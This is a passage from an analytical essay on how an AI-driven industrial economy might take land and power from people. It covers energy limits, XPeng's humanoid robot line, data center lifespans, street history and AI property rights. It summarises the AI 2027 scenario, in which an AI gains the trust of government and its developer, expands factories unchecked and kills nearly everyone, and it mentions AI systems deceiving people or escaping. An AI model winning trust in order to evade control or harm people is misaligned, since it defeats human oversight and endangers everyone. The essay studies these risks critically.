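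In practice, the doubling would slow before other users had no electricity left. Chips might become more efficient, or the price of electricity might rise until some of the machines' work became unprofitable. But higher prices alone would do little to protect households. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 2 kilowatts, it earns $1 per kilowatt-hour. American households pay less than 20 cents, so the chip's owner could pay several times as much. Regulators can prevent households from being outbid by setting their rates separately or by cutting off the machines first in a shortage, as Texas can already do with some data centers.

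More electricity also takes more land. A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. At that rate, all the electricity the world now uses would need about 350,000 square kilometers of panels, an area the size of Germany. Six doublings of electricity use would require 15 percent of the world's land, and nine would require more than all of it. Nuclear plants take up much less room, so this is only an illustration, but people can't add land as they add power plants.

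### XPeng's first robot

On September 8, 2026, the Chinese carmaker XPeng opened a production line for humanoid robots in Guangzhou. The first robot, IRON, walked off the line by itself. According to XPENG (2026), more than 80 percent of the plant's core processes are automated. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) repeats the figure and attributes it to the company.

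Neither account defines a core process or says how many people work on the line. Xiaomi's phone line in Beijing has a similar automation figure, 81 percent, and 220 employees. Even if both lines need only a fifth of the usual labor, XPeng could make only five times as many robots with the same workforce before it had to hire. The percentage also leaves out suppliers, who may make the motors, chips and batteries in much less automated plants.

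XPeng calls the plant the world's first automated line for advanced humanoids. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* notes that nobody has independently verified this, and that one finished robot does not demonstrate volume production. In September the company aimed for mass production by the end of the year. TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) reports that by late November the company planned to start producing the robot's hardware in January 2027.

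XPeng's humanoid robot, IRON, will first work as a trainee sales assistant in the company's showrooms. An industrial explosion would require robots that build other robots, or at least mine copper or assemble machine tools. A humanoid that greets customers doesn't help produce more robots, however it was made. A better early sign would be a robot factory that kept increasing its output while it and its suppliers employed fewer people.

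XPeng designed its humanoid robot IRON for places built for people. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoid because most existing equipment is designed for human operators. They think manufacturers would later save a lot by designing equipment without human operators in mind. Binder agrees, and gives the example of a power tool mounted directly on a robotic arm, with no grip or trigger. If they are right, the first wave of capable robots would leave buildings much as they are, and people would lose access only when companies built the next generation of factories.

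### Robot zones and computer cities

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, places such an economy in special economic zones. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China create these zones in 2028 to speed up a military buildup. Officials waive the usual rules there, and an AI system plans production. Many unemployed people come for the high pay and build factories, following instructions from phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month.

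The zones are overcrowded by late 2029, so governments around the world approve more. By early 2030 robots have filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean, and the AI easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In this story, people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, before the first zone exists, because the AI has already won the trust of the government and the company that built it. The zones result from that loss. Officials keep the legal power to refuse an expansion but no longer use it. A real zone with lighter rules, such as the one Utah has approved for Stratos, is therefore an early stage of the same story only if the people who govern it have lost control in a similar way.

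In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined companies copying "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, by the billion and putting them to work. He chose emulations partly because he expected ordinary AI to take two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. Recent progress has made that estimate outdated, but his reasoning about geography applies to any workforce made of software.

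Hanson argues in *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that traffic limits the size of human cities. Emulated workers who meet in virtual offices don't cause traffic, so they could crowd together and gain more from being close. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he described a few tall, hot cities packed with computer hardware, with pipes for cooling fluid taking up about half the volume. Reason's review of Hanson's book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, points out that these cities would have no space to spare for people. Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that people would have the rest of the Earth "at least for a while". They would live on their investments.

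Hanson's cities would leave people plenty of room, but the robot zones in *AI 2027* would eventually leave none. They differ mostly because software benefits from being close together, while mines and solar panels have to spread out. A real machine economy would need both, so Hanson probably understates the land needed to power and supply his cities. Today's developers also seem to care more about electricity than closeness, and they build in places like Abilene and rural Utah.

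Neither scenario is evidence that anything of the kind will happen. Hanson's has people stop working almost at once, while *AI 2027* has displaced workers moving into the zones. Similarly, Davidson and Hadshar expect office workers to move into manual jobs, and Binder thinks factories might employ more people while the boom lasts. If so, the number of people working at industrial sites would rise before it fell. For a few years those workers would have the power to strike, much as construction unions do now, and this would be their last good opportunity to bargain over what came next.

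### What lasts and what wears out

The parts of a data center age at different rates. Owners replace most of the computers about every five years. Transformers and power lines can last forty years, and the building can last longer. Contracts to buy electricity often run for fifteen or twenty years, and Indiana's tax breaks for data centers can run for fifty.

The computers are also the most expensive part, so an owner has to decide every few years whether to spend billions of dollars again. If the owner decides not to, the site gradually falls out of use without any demolition. Ordinary permits let the owner install new machines indefinitely, but a local government could instead issue permits that expire with each generation of hardware, giving the public a chance to reconsider the site at the same time. Developers would object that banks charge more to lend against a building that might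 lose its permit in five years, and some would build elsewhere.

It is less certain what would replace a closed data center. The building could become a warehouse, but few businesses besides data centers and smelters can use a 500 MW grid connection. Old industrial sites often pass from one heavy user of power or water to the next. In 2009 Google bought a closed paper mill in Hamina, Finland, and turned it into a data center that draws seawater for cooling through the mill's old tunnel. So a data center's grid connection may keep a site in use for machines longer than the building does.

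If growth became as fast as Binder predicts, buildings would last for less time. He and Forethought discussed why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure, and *The AI industrial explosion part 3* includes short-lived equipment among the changes that could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The reason is that waiting becomes very expensive. If money doubles every year, a dollar of output next year is worth only 50 cents today. A factory with steady output would deliver

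1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97 percent

of its total value in its first five years. An owner would rather have a factory that lasted five years than one that lasted fifty, even if it were only 5 percent cheaper.

This weakens the premise that long-lived construction locks in a loss of control. The faster the machine economy grew, the less permanent its buildings would be. But the owner would probably put another factory on the same land, so people would get the site back only if someone could stop the rebuilding.

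### How people lost the street, and got some of it back

American city streets are a useful precedent, because people once shared them freely and then gave most of the space to machines. The historian Peter Norton describes this change in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Before the 1920s, children played in the street, vendors sold from carts, and people crossed wherever they liked. When cars began killing thousands of pedestrians a year, the public mostly blamed the drivers. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law that would have required every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour.

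Car dealers and automobile clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. The industry then worked to change who belonged in the street. It promoted the word "jaywalker", which mocked people as hicks who didn't know how to walk in a city, and supported rules like those Los Angeles adopted in 1925, which confined pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks. Pedestrians lost the street through changes in law and custom before the street itself was rebuilt. Decades of wider roads, parking lots and highways then made the change hard to undo.

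Some cities have reversed part of what they built for cars. In the Netherlands, where more than 3,000 people died in traffic in 1971, parents' and cyclists' groups campaigned for safer streets, and cities gradually rebuilt them with slower traffic and separate cycle paths. Around the same time, Utrecht replaced a stretch of its medieval moat with a motorway. Residents voted in 2002 for a plan that included restoring the canal, and in 2020 it again circled the old town. In Seoul, voters elected a mayor in 2002 who had promised to tear down an elevated highway through the city center, and by 2005 a stream and a park had replaced it.

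Physical infrastructure doesn't have to be permanent, then, but cars still dominate most American streets a century after Los Angeles changed its rules. The reversals also had advantages that a campaign against a data center might lack. Cities owned the streets, so they didn't have to buy anyone out. Residents used those streets every day, could see what they had lost, and could take buses, trains or bicycles instead. Few people would miss a rural field in the same way, and people may have no substitute for the services that data centers run.

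Speed is the other difference. Utrecht took 18 years after the vote to bring the water back to its canal. People could correct the siting of today's data centers at that pace, but they could not keep up with an industry whose share of electricity grew from 1 percent to 64 percent in six years. They would have to set limits on land and power before the growth began.

### Owners and voters at a distance

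Many economists would reply that people don't have to be in or near a factory to control it. Shareholders already own factories they have never visited. If robots did all the work, their owners could live on the profits and tell them what to make.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett extends this reply to AI systems with goals of their own. (He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.) *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving such systems legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive people or escape. They could then pursue their goals openly and legally, trading with people instead of fighting them, and the same law would protect people's property.

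In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi argues that AI systems would still respect human property even if they no longer needed human work and people lived purely as rentiers. Taking that property, he says, would damage the capital markets that the AI systems themselves relied on, because each system would have reason to expect that its own property might be taken next. In *The case for AI property rights*, he compares this with Alaska, where the other 49 states could change the Constitution and take about $1 trillion of property but don't.

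American history also offers a strong counterexample to Assadi's argument. In the nineteenth century, the US government took enormous areas of land from Native American nations while settlers' own property remained secure and investment boomed. Settlers didn't fear that they would be next, because the line between them and the victims was obvious. The line between people and AI systems would be at least as obvious. Assadi's argument works better if AI systems differ so much that none of them can be sure it won't be among the next to lose its property.

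Ownership may also protect wealth better than power. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that European aristocrats controlled most of the capital and the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost their relative power, in many countries peacefully. Many of them stayed rich. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, and many people might accept it if it came with a comfortable income.

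People who own little would be in more danger, because a homeowner can refuse to sell to a robot factory or sell at a high price, while a tenant pays more rent. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5 percent of household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve, so most of the gains would initially go to other people. Hanson said that humans without assets "may or may not get charity". A government could instead tax the machines or give every citizen a share in them, and then most people's security would depend more on politics than on property law.

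Through elected officials, voters can control machines they never see, as when New York's governor paused permits for large data centers. Binder doubts that this control would last under full automation, which he warns "could make every state a petrostate". Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison to rentier states. Norway's experience suggests that voters wouldn't necessarily lose control. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and its voters still replace their governments and have put much of the oil money into a public fund. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run the country, so its experience doesn't show what would happen in a state that could do without them.
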